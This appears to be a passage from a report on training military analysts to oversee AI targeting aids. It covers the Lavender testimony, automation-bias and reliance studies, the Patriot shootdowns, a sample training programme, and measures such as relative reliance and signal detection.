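The most direct evidence that AI advice changes how people feel about killing is testimony from Israel's war in Gaza. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. They said it marked up to 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army approved its use after a sample check found it about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, and called himself a stamp of approval.

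If both figures are right, about 3,700 of the people marked were not militants by the army's own standard. An analyst who spent 20 seconds checking each person's sex would find very few of them.

One officer said that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." This is nearly a textbook description of displaced responsibility. But the same officer also made the optimists' argument, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

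The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying it did not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

Later reporting supports parts of the officers' account. In *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), The New York Times reported that the army had used up much of its vetted list of targets within days and turned to an unproven system that used AI to find new ones on a vast scale. It also reported that an order on the first day let officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its forces had acted lawfully. Also in 2024, The Washington Post reported that senior Israeli officers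 had argued over the quality of AI-derived intelligence and whether the AI's recommendations got enough scrutiny.

This evidence doesn't establish how Lavender affected the people who used it. The officers chose to speak, they were describing their own conduct, and outsiders can't check how long they spent on each target. They were also grieving, under orders, and working to rules that permitted many civilian deaths, any of which could have made killing easier without any software. Still, instructors can learn from the testimony how people doing nearly the same job as the valley analyst talk when they are morally disengaged. It also suggests that whoever limits a check to 20 seconds has more influence than the analyst carrying it out.

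### Making analysts answerable before they decide

The obvious remedy is to tell people beforehand that they will have to explain their decisions. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this on students in a flight simulation. Students who expected to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but accountability eliminated the difference.

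Other attempts have failed. Besides the pilots, *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports a hiring experiment. The participants, mostly students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two posts. For each post, the AI dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. A control group got basic instructions. A second group also read that such systems make errors and that they should check everything relevant. A third read that European data-protection law obliged them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their reasoning.

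| | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first post | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Right applicants chosen, first post (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen, second post (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

People in the third group said that a sense of responsibility had made them check, but they did not differ significantly from the control group in the pages they opened. The error warning increased some kinds of checking but did not significantly improve choices, although people who got it rated their own decisions more highly than the control group did. The task may have been too easy to show an effect, as every group averaged more than four out of five.

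People reported feeling more responsible but did not check measurably more. This is a problem for the third premise and for any course that ends with a slide saying "you are responsible".

Accountability can reduce bias, have no effect on it or make it worse, depending on the circumstances, which may explain the mixed results (Lerner, 2003). An earlier review by Lerner and Tetlock, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), found that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they make up their minds, and when they must answer to someone whose opinion they don't know and who cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision. Analysts who have to account for how many alerts they clear will work faster. If they answer to an officer who plainly wants launchers, the easiest way to satisfy that officer is to find some. A better arrangement would be a reviewer outside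 the chain of command for the strike, who picks alerts at random, including confirmed ones, and asks what the analyst looked at.

### Reasons, consequences and the right to refuse

Many units could ask for a written reason with every confirmation. In two experiments by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017), having to justify randomly chosen judgments made people less confident but no more or less accurate. Lower confidence could be useful in people like the Australian trainees, who were overwhelmingly sure of their decisions even when they were wrong. But the better argument for written reasons is that they leave a record. A reviewer can compare "Two tubes, open at the front, no couplings" with the picture, whereas a drop-down menu with "consistent with launcher" as its first entry only gives analysts another button to click.

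Analysts could also find out what happened after they clicked. Bandura's theory predicts that this would counter the disregard of consequences, and an analyst who learns what the vehicle was can also improve. No trial appears to have tested this on people who use AI advice for targeting. Holbrook's experiments give one reason for caution. Before the task began, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. The pictures did not give participants a way to tell a civilian from an enemy, and most still gave in to a robot whose advice was random.

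Feedback on real strikes can also cause moral injury, and analysts who hear only about disasters may learn to reject every alert. A fairer method is to report the outcomes of a regular sample of confirmed and rejected alerts, including launchers the analysts correctly identified and launchers they wrongly rejected, and to offer support to anyone who learns that they helped to kill a civilian.

The right to refuse differs from these remedies because it changes what the analyst can do. Soldiers already have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, but a doubtful alert is not an unlawful order, and an analyst who delays one may just look slow. A protected refusal would let the analyst block a target by giving a reason. A superior could overrule the refusal only in writing and under their own name, and refusals could not count against the analyst in a performance report. Trainees would practise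 refusing an instructor who plays an impatient officer.

Some analysts would use such a right to avoid hard decisions, which does real harm when launchers are firing. A reviewer can look for this by checking how often refused targets turned out to be genuine. Relying on a right not to use the software at all would also be a mistake. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated more when they delegated vaguely, whether or not they had chosen to delegate.

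### Ethics training in Iraq

Evidence that training can change how soldiers treat civilians comes from a US Army brigade of about 3,500 in Iraq. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) describes training given seven to eight months into a 15-month tour. Leaders showed their soldiers film scenes and led discussions about them. The researchers compared anonymous surveys of 397 soldiers before the training and 421 soldiers three months after it.

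| Soldiers who said they | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |

These differences are large, and the three-month follow-up is longer than in most AI training studies. But the whole brigade got the training, so there was no untrained comparison group. Anything else that changed between the surveys could explain some of the improvement. The most obvious candidate is the amount of fighting, because the researchers found that combat exposure was the strongest predictor of unethical conduct. The soldiers also reported on themselves, shortly after their leaders had told them what the right answers were. Even so, two in five would not commit to reporting a comrade.

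The training was for soldiers who met civilians face to face and generally knew when they were mistreating them, but an analyst who confirms an alert on a pipe truck usually doesn't know that anything is wrong. The method may still carry over. When a commander sits down with the analysts, plays a recording of a rushed confirmation and says what they should have done, they learn something about the unit that they couldn't learn from an online module. Of the two results, the willingness to report is probably more relevant, since an analyst who sees colleagues confirming alerts unread must also decide whether to report them.

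### Responsibility without authority

Elish's crumple zone suggests an objection to this training. If a course teaches analysts that they are responsible, but they can't slow the queue, see the model's test results or stop a strike, it has mainly prepared them to take the blame. An organisation could even use a form the analyst signed on the course, acknowledging responsibility, as evidence that the analyst was at fault. After a disaster such as the strike on the school in Minab, several organisations would have reason to want that evidence.

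The objection is valid for many courses, and it also has a psychological side. People who feel answerable for things they can't change may disengage to protect themselves, or may suffer moral injury if they don't. Telling them more often that they are responsible would make both more likely.

There is still reason for courses to cover responsibility. Even an analyst with little authority decides whether to open last week's photograph and whether to mention the bicycle. Analysts who have never been told that these decisions are theirs are unlikely to demand the time to make them properly. The EU's AI Act likewise requires both competence and authority.

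A unit can reduce the unfairness by making each person answer only for what they control. The valley analyst answers for what they looked at and whether they passed on a doubt. The commander answers for the number of alerts per hour, and whoever set the threshold answers for the threshold. For an inquiry to follow this division, the log has to record the analyst's click, the time the schedule allowed for that alert, what the screen displayed, any refusal, and the name of the person who overruled it. If a unit won't record these things, its analysts have good reason to ask what the form is for before they sign it.

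## How a training programme can be built

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using the Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. Patriot's software classifies the objects its radar tracks, and in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. US Patriot units fired at 11 targets in that campaign, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), so nearly one in five was a friendly aircraft.

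The software mistook the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Afterwards, commanders wanted a further check before any launch, so they had units switch their launchers to standby, but they left the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that the battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18. The director either did not know that the order would cause a launch or forgot it under pressure.

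John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, warned the Army in 1992 about its trust in automatic mode, and in 2004 he helped to investigate the Patriot shootdowns. He concluded that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little preparation (quoted in Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006, *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*). In a drill, a crew learns a fixed series of steps and an instructor checks each one, so the crew can pass without having to ask whether the missile on the screen is real.

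The Army then added incidents like those of 2003 to its exercises and taught crews how to query the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen the training much. Hawley reports that in later tests of new Patriot software, crews still had incidents of the same sort, particularly when events departed from the script, so the rehearsals had not prepared them well for unfamiliar failures.

### Telling people that the system fails

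General lessons about AI did little to help students who read about ChatGPT's limits, and doctors who had 20 hours of such lessons were still susceptible to planted errors. Hawley and colleagues list this kind of teaching among the "enemies of good training" because it teaches people about a job instead of how to do it.

In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a specific warning just before the work made people check more but did not significantly improve their choices. The question for a course is whether experiencing a failure adds anything to hearing about one.

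### Practice in which the system fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes a 2008 test of this with 23 engineering students, who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The students first spent four hours learning to find and fix faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers told them all that it could fail and that they should check it.

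For half of the students, the aid then worked perfectly throughout practice. For the others, it missed two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected faults. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes with an aid that was right about the first nine faults, missed the 10th and 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Warned only | Warned and saw the aid miss faults |
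|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Experiencing missed faults strongly affected how students handled the next missed fault, but not how they handled the wrong diagnosis, which about three-quarters of each group followed. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings throughout the test, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed it had opened every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong, so a course can't assume that people who look at the evidence will use it.

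By the second missed fault, the students who had only been warned were almost as alert as the others, because they had now seen the aid fail. The other group had learned during practice, before it mattered, that the aid could fail. In the valley, the first real failure might be a launcher that fires on a village.

Manzey, Bahner and Hueper tried the reverse in an earlier experiment, which Bahner and colleagues describe. Students who saw wrong diagnoses during practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. In both experiments, people seem to have learned to distrust only one function of the aid. That is reasonable if the other functions are reliable, but it means a course has to include a failure of every function.

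These were small groups of students, and Bahner's participants met the wrong diagnosis only once. A later experiment used a similar simulation and a longer gap between training and testing. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours with one of three aids, which either was fully reliable, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. A week later, they took a three-hour test with both kinds of failure. Those who had practised with missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis, and wrong diagnoses caused far more errors than missed faults did. The differences in trust that training had created disappeared during the test. This supports the view that the benefit is narrow, and suggests that the effect of a single round of practice wears off or is overridden by newer experience.

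Trainees also need to find out when the system was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with a language model that had been told to argue for the right or the wrong answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right later persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had been wrong in four conversations in a row persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to distrust the model that was always wrong. Analysts probably need feedback at least as much, because they have to tell good alerts from bad ones, which is harder than telling a good adviser from a bad one, the task in these experiments.

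The share of wrong advice in training matters too. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, an experiment from 2026, 577 people watched an AI tool draw diagrams with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. The more errors they saw, the less they would pay to use it. A course in which half of the advice is wrong could therefore teach analysts to reject a system that is usually right. But if a detector is wrong on only 2% of its alerts, a realistic session of 50 alerts would contain about one error, too few to learn from. An instructor can start with many errors, tell analysts that the rate is inflated, and finish at the real rate.

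### Teaching where the model is weak

Failure practice shows people that a system can be wrong, while another method, called onboarding, tries to show them where. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes a program that compares people's past decisions with the model's results to find groups of similar cases in which people rely on the model when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should use it. A language model then describes each group, and the program corrects the description by looking for cases that it wrongly includes or leaves out. For example, one description changed from "highways at night" to "uncongested highways at night".

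Each group becomes a lesson. The trainee sees the model's answer to one example, judges the example, and learns whether each of them was right. They then read the description of the group, see how well people and the model do on it, and look through more examples. Anyone who gets a lesson wrong repeats it at the end.

The researchers tried this on two tasks, finding traffic lights in blurred road pictures and answering multiple-choice questions. Everyone who used the AI first got a short card with facts about it, such as where its training pictures came from and how accurate it was on different kinds of picture.

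| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI and the card | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People who also took the lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 points, enough for people using the AI to do better than either the AI alone or people alone. They made no difference to accuracy on the questions. The researchers suggest this is because the AI was so much better than people at the questions that there was little to gain, and because its written explanations often revealed its uncertainty. The valley is probably more like the traffic lights, since the pictures are unclear and a person can sometimes see what the detector can't.

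A simpler version of the lessons, with practice and feedback but no descriptions and a different way of grouping the pictures, reached 80.4%. The researchers take this as a sign that the gain came from more than familiarity with the task. But with 50 people in each group, chance could easily produce the gap between 80.4% and 82.6%, so ordinary practice with feedback may explain much of the gain. The results are also averages over all the test pictures, so they cannot show whether people improved on kinds of picture that no lesson covered.

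For the valley, these lessons might cover muddy yards, dusk, greenhouses and fresh snow. They can't replace a general habit of checking, because an analyst who has learned that the detector is weak in mud has no reason to be more careful with a new decoy made of pipe.

### Keeping the skill that the system replaces

An analyst can override a detector only if they can still read a picture without it. Experienced analysts who rely on the detector may lose this skill through lack of practice, and new ones may never acquire it. Hawley and colleagues write that in air defence, software that filters information for novices also hides the patterns they would have to learn to become experts. They leave open whether crews should learn first on less automated equipment.

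Medicine has recent evidence that people can lose skills when they work with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths in the bowel. It counts only examinations done without the AI. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4%. The centres did not introduce the AI at random, and changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Still, the doctors were experienced and the rate fell by about a fifth within months, which suggests that a unit cannot assume old skills will last.

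How much skill people lose may depend on how much the software takes over. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated of the aids they tested. The medical students in the experiment by Vicente and colleagues kept repeating an AI's mistake after the AI was gone, so an analyst may pick up bad habits from the software as well as lose practice.

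One remedy is to have analysts judge some pictures before they see the advice. This gives them practice and keeps the system's suggestion from swaying their initial opinion, a problem that Agudo and colleagues found. The software has to mix in pictures that triggered no alert, or analysts will soon realise that being asked for an opinion means the detector found something.

The method takes time, and people who have committed to an answer may reject good advice. It also gives analysts practice only in judging pictures that someone else has selected. Analysts need regular periods with the detector switched off so that they can practise searching. They may also find launchers that the detector missed.

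### Colleagues and commanders

Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. On the Vincennes, an officer warned that the aircraft might be commercial, but the crew still shot it down.

A unit can appoint a challenger, whose job is to argue that the alert is wrong. Intelligence services have long used challengers, and after the official inquiry into the Iraq war the UK Ministry of Defence published a handbook on how to make a "reasonable challenge". The evidence for doing this with AI advice comes more from accidents and analogy than from trials. Challengers can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outsiders known as Team B dispute its estimates of Soviet strength, and many of the team's alarming claims later proved exaggerated.

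Giving the challenger different information would help more than telling them to disagree. If they see the picture without the box, the label or the analyst's answer, any disagreement is based on what they saw, such as a vehicle that looked like a truck. The job should rotate, because colleagues learn to ignore a person who objects to everything. The officer should also have to answer the objection before the item moves on, which nobody on the Vincennes had to do.

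Training in colleagues' jobs also teaches people how their work affects and depends on other stations. The Patriot tactical director gave an order whose effect depended on a setting in another control station. After a few shifts there, the director might have known what "ready" would do. In the valley, an analyst who sits in the officer's chair will see that the officer's screen shows only "rocket launcher, confirmed", and may start writing "tubes partly hidden, could be pipe" in the notes. An officer who works through the alert queue will learn how little anyone can check in 20 seconds.

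Commanders need training because they set the pace at which analysts work. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to train commanders and technical staff, as well as operators, in how these systems fail. Hawley's history of Patriot suggests that commanders in particular should study near misses. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War and similar incidents in later tests, the Army was so pleased with the system's performance that it cut crews' training and relied more on automatic mode. A commander's course could consist largely of reading about the unit's own near misses and then clearing a queue that contains known errors, at the speed the commander has set for everyone else.

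### A sample programme for the valley

The programme below is an illustration. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the hours are based on judgment. It assumes ten analysts already qualified to read drone pictures.

| Part | Hours | What the analysts do |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided reading | 12 | Tell launchers from farm vehicles with the detector off |
| System facts | 2 | Learn the threshold, the test conditions and the usual share of false alerts |
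| Weak spots | 6 | Take lessons on mud, dusk, greenhouses and snow |
| Failure practice | 12 | Work through alerts, silences and summaries, some of them wrong |
| Crew exercises | 6 | Swap jobs, challenge a colleague and refuse an impatient officer |
| Final exercise | 2 | Work a full queue that includes a failure nobody has practised |

Unaided reading comes first and gets a large share of the time because there is better evidence that skill at the task protects against over-reliance than that lessons about AI do. It also avoids the risk of novices learning what a launcher looks like from the detector's boxes. Analysts need the facts about the system to interpret a score, but these get only two hours because there is little evidence that facts alone change what people do.

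The lessons on weak spots follow the onboarding study and add a writing exercise from an earlier design, *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), in which trainees looked at similar examples and wrote a sentence about what they had in common. Here trainees would write their sentence first and then compare it with the unit's description, so that the instructor can see whether each trainee has learned "be careful in mud" or "reject everything in mud".

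Failure practice consists of six two-hour sessions. Each session has 40 pictures and leaves about half the time for feedback. Twenty pictures carry an alert, and eight of those alerts are wrong. This 40% rate matches the valley's real queue, so the sessions do not need to inflate it. Two of the 20 pictures without an alert contain a launcher. Of the 12 alerts that correctly identify a launcher, two come with a different error, such as an outdated site record or a language model's summary that cites a report nobody can find. The missed launchers and these other errors are included because Bahner's students learned to watch only for the kind of failure they had practised.

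These rarer failures are much more common in the sessions than in real work, and the instructor tells the analysts this. The sixth session includes only one, to get analysts used to looking for something that is usually absent. After each picture, the analyst learns what the vehicle was and which clue would have identified it, since the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people learn little about an adviser without feedback. The instructor also needs a large stock of pictures, because Hawley and colleagues warn that trainees recognise a scenario after about three uses and begin to game it.

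The evidence is weakest for the crew exercises. It comes mainly from the Patriot and Vincennes inquiries and from the ethics training in Iraq, where leaders took part and soldiers became more willing to report misconduct. The officer and the commander attend all six hours.

The final exercise includes one kind of failure that the instructor left out of earlier practice, such as a picture with the wrong date. If analysts catch the failures they practised but miss this one, they have learned to recognise specific failures without forming a general habit of checking.

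Afterwards each analyst trains for four hours a month, with two hours spent searching pictures with the detector off, one on fresh failure practice and one reading the override log with colleagues. On ordinary shifts, the software also hides the advice for 30 of the month's 150 alerts until the analyst has given an answer. These alerts are mixed with 30 pictures that had none. The training is monthly because of the Polish results and because differences in trust had faded in the test a week later, but no study shows that four hours is enough.

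Forty hours also won't make anyone an expert. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching an entry level of expertise in a complex job takes at least 5,000 hours of practice. They found that a US Patriot officer could qualify in about eight months, while qualifying took at least 31 months in Israel and 28 to 40 months for American air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports. These comparisons are a reason to pair new analysts with experienced ones for a long time after the course, and not to move people to another post just as they become good at the job. They don't show that longer training prevents accidents.

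A model update can make some of the training wrong. Suppose the old detector raised 60 alerts in muddy yards, of which 18 were launchers and 42 were false alarms. The makers fix the problem, and the new version raises 25 alerts there, 18 for the same launchers and seven false. An analyst who still rejects every alert in mud now misses 18 launchers to avoid seven false alarms, so the old rule does more harm than good. The unit therefore runs its fixed set of test pictures through each new version before anyone uses it, and retrains analysts on what has changed.

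| What has changed | What analysts do before using the new version |
|---|---|
| The threshold | Read the new facts and judge 20 fresh pictures, with feedback |
| The share of wrong alerts or missed launchers on any kind of ground, by more than 10 points up or down | Repeat the lessons on weak spots and one session of failure practice |
| The kind of output, for example a new written summary | Do full failure practice on that output |

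The 10-point limit is arbitrary, and a unit with few test pictures might need a wider one so that chance variation doesn't trigger retraining. The last row follows from Bahner's results, since a written summary is a new function of the aid.

### Whether redesign would do more than training

Someone could object that this effort is misdirected. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that practice does not easily overcome complacency, that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that both affect experts as well as novices. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, which is a workload problem. Hawley himself came to think that it is in many respects unreasonable to ask people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Kahn (2025) adds in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that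 putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security.

Much of this is right. After the Patriot shootdowns, engineers added a setting called Weapon Safe, which stops the system from firing until an operator agrees. It prevents accidental launches on every shift, even when operators are tired and have forgotten their training. In the valley, software that automatically puts last week's photograph beside today's would probably catch more pipe trucks than an hour of instruction. Spending an extra minute on each of 150 alerts would take the unit two and a half hours a month, far less than the monthly training, so it makes little sense for a commander to pay for the course but refuse the extra minute.

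Training can help, even if it may be impossible to prevent automation bias entirely. Bahner's students overlooked the first fault the system missed far less often after practice. Redesign can also fail. In the onboarding study, people who got on-screen tips about when to use the AI's answer, but no lessons, did not do significantly better on the traffic-light task. On the multiple-choice questions they scored 69.8%, compared with 75.0% for people without tips.

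Changing a system without retraining its users can also be dangerous. Commanders put Patriot's launchers on standby to prevent mistaken launches, but the tactical director then gave a misjudged order that caused one. Hawley's team later found that each improvement to Patriot's design created a need for new training, and wrote in Armed Forces Journal that the link was stronger than they had expected. Weapon Safe still depends on an operator who can tell a false missile from a real one before agreeing to fire.

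Training depends just as much on the system's design. Analysts need software that can hide its advice until they have made their own judgement, and a training mode that accepts planted errors so they can practise on failures. Lessons on a model's weak spots can't be written unless its maker releases the test results. A unit buying a new system should put these requirements in the contract, because Hawley found that by the time the military tests a system with real crews, it is usually too late to change it.

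## How to find out whether the training works

After the 40-hour course, the ten valley analysts could still confirm as many pipe trucks as before, even if they rate the course 4.6 out of 5, answer nine in ten quiz questions correctly and say they now trust the detector less.

Ratings show whether people liked the course, and a quiz shows what they remember. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that someone can know that language models make things up and still fail to notice when it happens in their own work under time pressure. It cites a review of 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which asked people to perform a task.

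Reported trust is only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI more did follow its advice more often, but their ratings explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Even ratings that predicted this perfectly would reveal little about whether that reliance was appropriate, because following advice often is sensible when the advice is usually right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments and concludes that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

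Ordinary work is a poor test too. If 2% of alerts are wrong, more than a third of 50-alert batches contain no errors. A supervisor would have to watch an analyst handle about 1,000 alerts to see 20 wrong ones, and often wouldn't know which ones were wrong because nobody checks them on site. To measure how well analysts catch errors, a unit needs cases with known answers.

### Two measures of reliance

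Many studies count how often people end up with the right answer when the advice is right. This mixes people who changed their minds with people who already agreed. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate them by having each person answer, see the advice and answer again. They then count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right:

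- Relative self-reliance = right answers the person kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong
- Relative AI reliance = wrong answers the person corrected by following the advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right

Suppose a valley analyst judges 200 pictures in this way, deciding each time whether the vehicle is a launcher.

| First answer and advice | Pictures | Right in the end | Measure |
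|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst right, detector wrong | 40 | 30 | Self-reliance 0.75 |
| Analyst wrong, detector right | 60 | 36 | AI reliance 0.60 |
| Both right | 90 | 90 | Not counted |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | Not counted |

The analyst alone would have been right on 130 pictures (65%) and the detector alone on 150 (75%). Together they were right on 156 (78%). Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the pair does better than either would alone, so this analyst's reliance meets their condition.

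A course has to report both measures. An analyst who rejects all advice scores 1 for self-reliance and 0 for AI reliance, and one who accepts all of it scores 0 and 1. One who tosses a coin at every disagreement scores about 0.5 on each. Each pair adds up to 1, and none of these analysts can tell good advice from bad. The analyst in the table switched in 60% of the cases where the advice was right and 25% of those where it was wrong, which gives 0.6 for AI reliance and 0.75 for self-reliance, a total of 1.35.

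Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and gave them AI advice that was right half the time. People who saw only the advice had a self-reliance of 71.87% and an AI reliance of 29.59%, which add up to about 101%. They switched in about 28% of cases when the advice was wrong and 30% when it was right, so they hardly distinguished the two and mostly stuck to their first answers. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Another group also saw which words had influenced the AI. Their self-reliance was 69.45% and their AI reliance 38.87%, a total of about 108%, which suggests a small ability to tell good advice from bad.

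Later experiments confirm that one number is not enough to measure reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations raised AI reliance and lowered self-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). Someone who saw only the overall score might have thought people had become better at catching errors.

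The two measures also don't show whether an analyst should follow the detector more often. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides an analyst's shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the advice too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose the best possible reader of the same 200 pictures, with the same advice, would get 85% right. If that reader had to follow the detector exactly as often as our analyst did, in 46 of the 100 disagreements, the figure would be 82%. The analyst got 78%. Three points of the shortfall therefore come from following the detector too seldom and four from choosing the wrong cases. (Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining person and AI could add, here the ten points between 75% and 85%, which gives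 0.3 and 0.4.)

This split explains an apparent contradiction in the research. Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on the AI too little, yet most of their errors come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they rely on it too much. They may be following the AI in the wrong cases. For the valley, telling analysts how accurate the detector is might recover the three points, but recovering the four would take practice at reading pictures. The drawback is that someone has to estimate how well the best possible reader would do, which is hard for a small unit.

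### Better judgement or more suspicion

Signal detection theory measures separately how well people tell two things apart and how readily they choose one answer. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who supervise AI. This method does not require analysts to answer first without the AI's advice, so it suits the valley's ordinary alerts.

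Let H be the share of wrong alerts that an analyst rejects, and F the share of right alerts that the analyst rejects. Then:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. A higher d′ means the analyst is better at telling wrong alerts from right ones. A positive c means the analyst leans towards accepting alerts, and a negative c towards rejecting them.

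Here are invented results for an analyst who judges the valley's usual 150 alerts before training and after either of two courses:

| | Wrong alerts rejected (of 60) | Right alerts rejected (of 90) | d′ | c | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 9 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 74% |
| After a course that teaches suspicion | 48 | 30 | 1.27 | −0.21 | 72% |
| After a course that teaches picture reading | 48 | 9 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 86% |

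Both courses raised the number of errors caught from 30 to 48, but the course in suspicion did not change d′ and caused the unit to lose 21 more launchers. A commander who counted only the errors caught would think the two courses equally good.

Leaning one way is not a fault in itself. The best criterion depends on how common wrong alerts are and on what each mistake costs. In a simplified version of the standard rule, an analyst should reject an alert when what they see is at least this many times as likely if the alert is wrong as if it is right:

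(share of alerts that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (cost of rejecting a right alert ÷ cost of confirming a wrong one)

If 40% of alerts are wrong and both mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold for rejecting an alert is a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If only 2% are wrong, it is 49, or 4.9 if confirming a farmer's truck as a launcher is ten times as bad as rejecting a real launcher. An analyst whose threshold is right for a practice queue full of errors may therefore be much too suspicious on a real shift.

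Overall accuracy can hide such a change. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence than people who worked alone to say the theme was there. People who had only the tools did not differ significantly from those who worked alone. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but shifted just as much. The participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, but the valley's detector also makes recommendations. A similar shift there would mean more farm trucks going forward with no change in the unit's accuracy.

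### A fair trial

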